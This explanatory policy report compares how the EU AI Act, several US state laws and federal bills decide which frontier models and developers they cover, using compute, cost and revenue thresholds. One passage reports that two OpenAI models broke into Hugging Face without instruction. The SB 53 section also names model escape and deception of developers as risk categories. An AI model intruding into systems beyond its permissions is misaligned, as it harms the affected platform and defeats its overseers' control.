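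Most providers of the most advanced models show that they comply with the Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which contains more specific commitments. Providers that don't sign must explain how their own measures comply with the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code, and may receive more requests for information.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations until 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

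The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the limit is €15 million, which could be far more than 3 per cent of their turnover.

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers to use the "technical compliance dialogue", a private exchange with a provider about its practices. It says it will use its formal enforcement powers where such talks are not enough.

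The AI Office used these powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. All recipients had to answer questions about the general duties, and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

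The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave some details in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they stop people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Some leading developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

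The requests followed several security incidents at large AI companies. According to 高, OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone telling them to. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. No fine or recall appears to have followed by early December.

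The AI Office may not have enough people for this work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office has opened channels for the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models to report problems. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies.

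Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that even with such access, the office would be enforcing rules whose key terms, including "frontier" and "safe", the companies still partly define. This criticism applies less to which companies the Act covers than to what it requires of them. The Act fixes the 10^25 threshold, so a company cannot redefine it, although the company does supply the compute estimate and, in most cases, the evidence about how capable the model is.

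## Which models and developers do American laws cover?

California law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how well it performs. New York and Illinois will apply the same rule from 1 January 2027. All three states then sort developers by revenue and place most of the duties on the larger ones. Congress has passed no equivalent law, although two proposals from 2026 would set the same threshold nationally and override much of the states' legislation.

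### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president demand information from industry. It applied to companies of any revenue that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. For any model above the order's provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, these companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who owned and held the model's parameters, and how they protected the training run and the parameters from theft. They also had to share the results of red-teaming (adversarial tests).

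The order also required owners of large computing clusters to report. It set the threshold for clusters by speed, at 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre. A cluster running at that speed would need about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, so the government could have learned of a very large project from its equipment as well as from its training plans.

The order required reports but gave the government no power to block a model. The Department of Commerce proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Trump administration has since issued its own order, which sets up voluntary oversight of frontier models. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, that order contains no compute threshold and lets the director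 of the National Security Agency choose which models it covers.

### California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a working group to propose a policy for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Bommasani and colleagues wrote the group's report. On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

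The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Including integer operations makes the count slightly broader than the EU's, which covers only floating-point operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that the total also includes computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

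A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model, if it intends to use enough compute to meet the legal threshold. A start-up that plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations therefore qualifies on the day the run begins.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but it does not have to include any safety test results.

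The developer must also avoid materially false or misleading statements about "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

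Finally, every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A break-in that harmed only computer systems, like the one at Hugging Face, would probably not count unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a much greater catastrophic risk.

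A large frontier developer, with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, has considerably more duties. It must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies and how it protects unreleased parameters. It must add summaries of its risk assessments to each transparency report and, normally every three months, send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. This last duty matters because a developer can use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it.

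Each large developer sets its own capability thresholds, and the law holds the company to them. The state does not decide what level of risk is acceptable. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents this approach as a way to produce evidence for later policy. It argues that companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their safety practices and tries to check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Neither argument explains why a developer's duty to disclose its test results should depend on its revenue.

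California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty section covers only large frontier developers, which further weakens the rules for the lower tier. A company with $400 million in revenue could train a frontier model, release it without the short transparency report and face no penalty under that section. An employee could still sue the company for whistleblower retaliation.

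### What California does about models below its threshold

Some provisions of SB 53 also apply to smaller models. The whistleblower chapter protects safety staff who report a catastrophic risk from any "foundation model", a category with no compute minimum. Suppose a frontier developer also trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and an employee responsible for managing safety incidents warns the attorney general that the model could help someone build a weapon. The developer may not retaliate, even though it does not have to publish a transparency report for that model. The chapter does not protect staff at a company that has never started training a frontier model. The law also encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models.

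Legislators wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state might then need more legislation. They also said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies.

The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. These are the main practical advantages of a compute threshold, so the criteria favour keeping one, though not necessarily at 10^26. The department cannot change the number itself, because that would take a new law.

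### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but objected that its text would burden large models "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on amendments with the legislature, and signed them on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as close to California's, with a few important differences.

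According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's amended RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a frontier model and drops a separate test of training cost. The act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, as quoted in the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A company therefore cannot avoid the act simply by training its models in another state or country.

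The duties again come in two tiers. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report and must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state and publish and follow a safety framework, which Davis Polk counts among the act's most significant duties. All these duties begin on 1 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises companies to work out before then which tier they belong to.

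New York has also given an existing regulator, the Department of Financial Services, broad power to write and enforce rules. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly receives reports, and SB 53 lets it make rules only to accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's. If developers' frameworks are vague, New York may be able to demand more detail without new legislation.

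### Illinois SB 315

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state approach as emerging, because the definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York. In the engrossed text that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's phrase "integer or floating-point operations" and its three conditions for a foundation model.

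Illinois requires the same short transparency report from every frontier developer as California does. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has happened. This period can start earlier than California's, which starts when the developer discovers the incident.

As in California, large frontier developers must write and follow a framework. They must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

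The audit is the main improvement on California's law. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act, including its own framework, and assesses its internal controls, but has no duty to decide whether the model is safe. A company that set itself undemanding capability thresholds and kept to them could pass.

Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives 1 January 2027 as the act's starting date and 2028 as the start of many of its duties. In the Senate's text, the duties that start on 1 January 2028 are the framework and the audit, while a large developer must file a disclosure statement from the start of 2027. The statement names the company's main owners, and the company pays a share of the programme's running costs. As in California, the general penalties apply only to large frontier developers. They are up to $1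 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

### One company under three laws

A company with $2 billion in annual revenue that releases a frontier model in March 2027 would have different duties in California, New York and Illinois. California and New York would require it to have published a framework by then, but Illinois would not until January 2028. The company would also need to have filed disclosure statements in New York and Illinois. If someone stole the model's parameters and a person was injured as a result, the company would have 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois and 15 days to tell California, apart from any emergency warning. Only Illinois will eventually require an audit.

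A company with $100 million in revenue and the same model would have to provide the short transparency report and the incident reports, but not a framework, disclosure statement or audit. If it had trained the model with 9 × 10^25 operations, none of the three states would require any of these.

The law firm Crowell & Moring argues that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which includes practically every major developer in the world. Collecting a penalty from a foreign company with no American business could be much harder. The firm reports that only a handful of models so far were trained with more than 10^26 operations, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

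### The federal proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a broad discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Unlike the state laws, the draft also sets a revenue minimum for its lowest tier. A company that had revenue of $50 million or less in the previous year would not be a frontier developer, regardless of what models it had trained.

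Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report that includes its assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers, again those with more than $500 million in revenue, would also have to publish a framework. Independent organisations licensed by the federal government would audit developers and judge whether their safeguards were adequate, which goes further than the Illinois audit.

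In return, the draft would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". This ban and the federal transparency and audit duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. States could still regulate how people distribute and use models after release. But the ban would apply regardless of how much compute a model used. If a model trained with 10^25 operations were dangerous, states could not place duties on its development, and the federal duties would not cover it either.

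In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as part of the same wider project. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but divides developers into three tiers, described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The lowest tier, frontier developers, would include every company that trains a frontier model, regardless of revenue. These companies would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents within 72 hours. Unlike the lowest tier in California, they would also face real penalties, of up to $1 million a day for a violation.

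The upper tiers depend on both revenue and spending on AI development over the previous three years. A large frontier developer would need a framework and an annual audit of whether it follows that framework. A very large one would also need a licensed organisation to assess, at least every six months, whether its safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Making that comparison would require the kind of risk estimate that Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable.

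The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a frontier model, or its use, if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover modified copies of the model and any later model trained substantially on its outputs. This extension has no compute minimum and is the only way the bill reaches models below 10^26. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone knowingly acting with them, but not an unrelated company that had already downloaded the parameters. The Secretary could not suspend a dangerous small model that was neither a modified copy of a frontier model nor trained substantially on one's outputs.

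An official in the Department of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. The bill requires this official to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Cheaper hardware can justify a higher threshold because it lets more developers exceed the current one. But the official could not lower a threshold, even if better algorithms justified doing so.

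States could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports, and this ban would have no end date. Trahan's office says the ban is aimed at laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The ban on new incident-reporting duties covers any "AI model", so it appears to stop states from requiring reports about models too small to fall under the federal duties. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate the people who use AI.

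Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went to two House committees when it was introduced on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no later action as of September. The Great American AI Act remained a discussion draft. Another bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, also uses 10^26 operations but would let the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition, which Congress would have to approve. A draft from October 2026 uses 10^25 operations instead of the usual 10^26.

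### A fixed line and a presumption

A developer might spend 1.2 × 10^26 operations on a model that performs no better than older, smaller ones. In the EU, the provider can submit test results and ask the Commission to release it from the systemic-risk duties. California has no such procedure, so the model remains a frontier model. For a small developer, this adds little work, because it involves a short report and an honest account of any incidents. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger only light duties, which supports California's approach to small developers. Their argument is less convincing for a large developer, which must apply its whole framework to the weak model, although it should find little to do once it has assessed the model's risks.

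If a developer matched the best models using only 8 × 10^24 operations, the European Commission could designate the model and impose the full set of duties. The definitions in California and Illinois give no official that power, and New York adopted the same definition. The states' duties are light, but that doesn't justify the gap, because this developer would have no duties under these laws, even with revenue in the billions.

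The difference is smaller in practice than in the legal text, since the Commission does not appear to have designated any model so far. A fixed threshold also has the advantage that a company cannot win an exemption by argument. The disadvantage is that American lawmakers must themselves notice when capable models begin to appear below 10^26 operations, and then pass another law to cover them.

| Instrument | Compute line | Money line | Can the developer rebut? | Can officials designate a model below the line? | Status in early December 2026 |
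|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk class | 10^25 FLOP | None | Yes | Yes | In force; the Commission can fine providers since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | None | No | No, but the Department of Commerce could redefine the line | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million annual revenue for the upper tier | No | No | In force since January 2026 |
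| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million annual revenue for the upper tier | No | No | Enacted; starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million annual revenue for the upper tier | No | No | Enacted; starts January 2027, with audits and frameworks from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 operations | Over $50 million annual revenue to be covered; over $500 million for the upper tier | No | No | Discussion draft |
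| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | 10^26 operations; officials could only raise it | Over three years: $50 million revenue and $1 billion AI spending for the middle tier; $5 billion and $10 billion for the top tier | No | No, but emergency orders could cover smaller models derived from a frontier model | Introduced July 2026; referred to House committees |

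## What does a threshold in dollars add to one in operations?

When a law adds a dollar threshold to a compute threshold, it can cover fewer models if they must exceed both, or more if exceeding either is enough. American lawmakers have mostly required both, usually to protect smaller companies. They have measured money in four ways.

| What the law measures | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one training run | Over $100 million (California's SB 1047, vetoed) | To spare developers once large runs become cheap |
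| Cost of modifying a model | Over $10 million (SB 1047) | To catch companies that substantially retrain someone else's model, and spare those that only adjust it |
| Developer's revenue | Over $500 million in the previous year (California's SB 53) | To spare companies with less income from the stricter duties |
| Developer's research spending | Over $1 billion in 12 months (California's SB 27, proposed) | To catch companies that are building advanced AI, whatever they earn |

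### SB 1047's two cost tests

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024) covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if that computing power cost more than $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain that legislators added the cost test to answer a common criticism that, as computation became cheaper, a threshold of 10^26 operations alone would come to cover far more than the leading models.

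The bill also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A company that did this became the new model's developer and took on the full duties. The original developer remained responsible for lesser "derivatives" of its model, but the clause on fine-tuned derivatives also had a $10 million minimum. In what looks like a drafting mistake, the clause's literal text left out a fine-tune costing $1 million, even one that removed the model's safeguards.

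From 2027, a state agency could have changed both compute figures but not the dollar figures, which would have risen only with inflation. The agency would therefore have had little power to extend the law to smaller models. If it had lowered the main threshold to 10^25 operations, a training run of that size would still have been exempt, because it cost roughly $14 million in 2024 and the law also required a cost above $100 million.

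In his veto message, reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Governor Newsom objected that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models. He warned of a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might become "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting.

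Newsom was right about the small models, and the cost test widened this gap in the bill's coverage. But considering whether models were used in high-risk settings would not have closed it, since someone using a small model to design a weapon is unlikely to do it where regulators are supervising. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, dropped the $100 million test and kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, so small specialised models are still outside the law. The biggest change was in how much the law required of the models it covered.

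### What 10^26 operations cost

The cost of a training run depends on how fast the chips work in practice and what they cost to rent. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what Meta achieved on each H100 when training Llama 3, the calculation is:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, this comes to about $140 million, so the run would have met SB 1047's cost threshold. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, March 2024) used the same hourly price but assumed training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. That lowered the cost to $69 million, so a run with the same number of operations would have fallen below the threshold.

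The table adds Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100. The B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. The B200 rows assume that a developer achieves 40 per cent of the peak and pays $3 an hour to rent each chip. Actual rents vary a lot with the supplier and contract length.

| Chip and number format | Useful operations per second | Rent per hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
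|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit (Clark's figures) | 1.9 × 10^14 | $0.80 | $119 million | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| H100, 16-bit | 4 × 10^14 | $2 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| H100, 8-bit (Clark's figures) | 8 × 10^14 | $2 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| B200, 16-bit | 9 × 10^14 | $3 | $93 million | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| B200, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10^15 | $3 | $46 million | 2.2 × 10^26 |

The last column shows when the cost test starts to matter. While $100 million buys fewer than 10^26 operations, every run above the compute threshold also costs more than $100 million, so the cost test makes no difference. Once $100 million buys more than that, the cost test decides which models the law covers. SB 1047 would have exempted a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations on B200s using 8-bit numbers.

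The exemption would have kept growing as computing prices fell. If the price trend that Heim and Koessler cite continued from the H100's 16-bit figure in 2024, $100 million would buy 10^26 operations after about a year and 10^27 after about eight. Adjusting the $100 million for inflation would have raised the effective threshold further.

Whether this is a fault depends on the law's purpose. A lawmaker who wants to watch only the few leading companies may welcome a threshold that rises as computation gets cheaper, because those companies will probably keep spending more than $100 million on a run. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether it cost $60 million or $140 million to train. If the law is meant to cover all models with such dangerous abilities, a dollar threshold will exempt more of them as training gets cheaper.

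### Whose prices, and which costs?

SB 1047 calculated training cost from "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", as the developer reasonably assessed them. A company that owned its chips could not claim that its run had cost only the electricity, and one with a large discount from a cloud supplier had to use the market price. Because the bill fixed prices at the start, a later fall in cloud prices could not exempt a model halfway through training. The bill had no rule for which chips to average over, or for a company's own custom chips, which may have no market price.

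Counting failed runs can also push a model over the cost threshold. Clark multiplied his estimates by 1.5 to allow for bugs and hardware problems, which raised the H100 figure from $69 million to $104 million, just over SB 1047's minimum. The bill referred to the computing power used to train the model and did not mention abandoned attempts. It excluded salaries because it counted only the cost of computing.

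*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues for a much broader count that includes discarded versions of the model, bought data and services, and the training of any stronger model that the developer used as a teacher. A developer that counts only the final run can report a misleadingly low cost, as the paper says DeepSeek did with its figure of less than $6 million for V3. The proposed count leaves out human labour and hardware purchases. Developers could also subtract work done only to reduce risks to society, such as testing for national security dangers, so that they don't cut safety work to stay below a threshold. Each developer would have to justify its figures in an itemised report that others could audit.

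Casper and colleagues would also let either threshold trigger the law by itself. Text written by people costs a lot of money but uses no computation, while text generated by a model can be cheap but use a lot of computation. If the law applied only to developers that exceeded both thresholds, a developer could shift its spending from one kind of data to the other and stay below whichever threshold was easier to avoid. A dollar threshold can also cover work that a count of operations misses. A developer that pays for another company's model to generate training data may not know how much computation that took, but it will have a record of what it paid.

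That reasoning is sound about evasion. But an independent dollar threshold would also cover some expensive models that used little computation, and legislators in California and New York added cost tests to their bills to cover fewer models.

### New York's test for distilled models

New York's original RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, came closest to using a dollar threshold to cover more models. According to the text on the New York State Senate's website, the act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, or one made by "knowledge distillation" from such a model at a compute cost of over $5 million. The act used distillation to mean training a smaller model on a larger one, or on its outputs, to give the smaller model similar capabilities.

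The distillation test had no minimum number of operations. At the 2024 rates above, $5 million bought about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the act could have covered a distilled model with less than 4% of the training compute that other models needed to qualify. This was a sensible way to cover small models, because a model that imitates a dangerous one may also be dangerous, and imitation is much cheaper than training from scratch.

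In practice the test would mostly have covered small models from large companies. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the act applied to "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have made a frontier model under the act, but it would have had no obligations unless its total spending on such computing passed $100 million.

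New York's amendments of March 2026 removed both the $100 million minimum and the distillation test, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Governor Hochul wanted the state's law to match California's, which had no distillation test. The National Law Review quotes the aim of "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" and describes the $500 million revenue test as the replacement for the cost tests. Uniform definitions make compliance easier, but they are not evidence that distilled models are safe.

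Deleting the $100 million minimum widened New York's definition of a frontier model, which now includes a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $80 million. The other deletion narrowed the definition, so a distilled model trained with 10^25 operations no longer qualifies, whatever it cost.

### Why California settled on $500 million in revenue

Revenue is easier to establish than the cost of a training run, because companies already report revenue to tax authorities and investors, and nobody has to decide which chips or failed runs to include. But revenue measures the developer's whole business rather than the model.

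SB 53's $500 million revenue test looks like the result of bargaining. An earlier version set the test at $100 million, and the Assembly committee lists the increase among changes made "to address opposition concerns". In the same round of changes, legislators dropped the bill's requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee explains the two tiers of duties as a way to put the stricter ones on "better-resourced" developers, but it gives no evidence that companies become more dangerous, or better able to comply, at $500 million in revenue.

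Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also reports concern that companies might arrange their operations to keep revenue below $500 million. Because affiliates' revenue counts too, a large company cannot avoid the law by moving its AI research into a subsidiary that sells nothing.

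The revenue test leaves out companies that rely on investors' money, because investment is not revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product. Such a company could afford several training runs of 10^26 operations. It would have only the lighter duties under SB 53, and if it kept the model for its own use, it would not have to publish even the short transparency report. The same would be true of a non-profit with rich donors, and might be true of a developer that gives its models away.

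A fast-growing company also enters the stricter tier later, because the tier depends on revenue from the previous calendar year. If its revenue rose from $400 million in 2026 to $4 billion in 2027, it would stay in the lighter tier until January 2028. But a retailer with billions in sales would enter the stricter tier with its first frontier model, even if the model performed poorly.

Revenue is a weak measure of whether a developer can afford the stricter duties. Training with 10^26 operations still costs tens of millions of dollars on the newest chips in the table, and a developer that can pay for that can probably also pay a few people to write a framework and assess the model. The revenue test makes more sense as protection for small companies in the future, if such runs come to cost a few million dollars and those companies do them routinely.

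### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company's spending should decide whether the law applies. Their sample definition has no compute threshold and covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and suggest that a law could instead count only spending on computation, or combine a spending threshold with a compute threshold.

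Their first reason is that the leading companies change more slowly than the leading models. Training methods shift within months, and a law based on training compute must keep up. OpenAI's small o1-mini model, for example, beat many larger models at coding in 2024 but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's thresholds. Legislators without a technical background can more easily follow which companies spend billions on AI than how training methods are changing.

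They also point to dangers that do not come from any single model, which a law about individual models could miss. A developer might fail to protect a research secret that would let a hostile government build powerful models. An employee might sabotage the developer's safety systems. Or a developer might have a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge, and the two could be dangerous together.

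American regulators approve medicines one product at a time, because a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through something its maker does later. But they already supervise banks as institutions, because a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. They would have a developer report regularly on new abilities in any of its models, which would avoid arguments about whether an update counts as a new model.

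One objection is that a company could split its research among several legal entities, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks, for instance by treating companies under common control as one. They add that an attempt would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

They have more trouble with the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far behind the leaders. In that case, they write, regulating the largest spenders would still be necessary but not enough. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate the rest, and suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

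Their proposal also has accounting problems, because a company with many products would have to decide how much of a shared data centre or an engineer's salary belongs to advanced AI research. Accountants regularly deal with such questions, which is an advantage over counting operations. The sample definition is harder to apply where it refers to systems with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", since a company could dispute whether its research had that aim.

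### SB 27 and research on smaller models

California may soon test the idea. White reported in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that state senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27) on 7 December 2026. The legislature will start work in earnest on 4 January 2027.

SB 27's strictest rules would apply to a "very large frontier developer", one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain that this spending includes computation and staff pay, which SB 1047 did not count. The test does not include revenue, so a company like Safe Superintelligence could qualify without selling anything.

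These developers could use only a limited share of their computing power for frontier research. They would also have to wait a set period after finishing a frontier model before using it to automate their own AI research. The bill does not yet specify the share or the length of the wait. Both rules would start on 1 April 2027.

Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that supports the bill and has advised one of its sponsors. They object mainly that both rules apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A company could automate its research with a new model just below that threshold, and that model might well be better than the older, larger models the company could use after the wait.

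The spending test has the same gap, because it counts only research on models above 10^25 operations. A company could spend $3 billion a year on AI research, with $900 million going to models above that threshold and the rest to smaller ones. It would not be a very large frontier developer, and could use as much of its computing power for research as it liked.

Lifland and colleagues also worry that start-ups could do research with a large developer's newest models without being subject to either rule, and that the results would get back to the developer. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below 10^25 operations. Removing it from the spending test as well would bring the bill close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's original idea of applying the law based on a company's total spending on advanced AI.

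## Which computation counts towards a threshold?

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model, 10^24 for reinforcement learning, 2 × 10^24 to generate private text for training it, and 3 × 10^24 on abandoned test runs. Pre-training and reinforcement learning total 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Including text generation raises the total to 1.1 × 10^25, and including the abandoned runs as well raises it to 1.4 × 10^25. The European Commission's rules count the text generation but not the abandoned runs, so the model exceeds the threshold. Under California's SB 53, the total for a similar model near that law's own threshold would be open to dispute.

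### What the Commission adds up

The AI Act sets its 10^25 threshold for the "cumulative" computation used in training. According to its preamble, this includes work meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (data produced by a model). In an annex to its Guidelines, the European Commission gives a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It decided against a complete list because training methods change too quickly.

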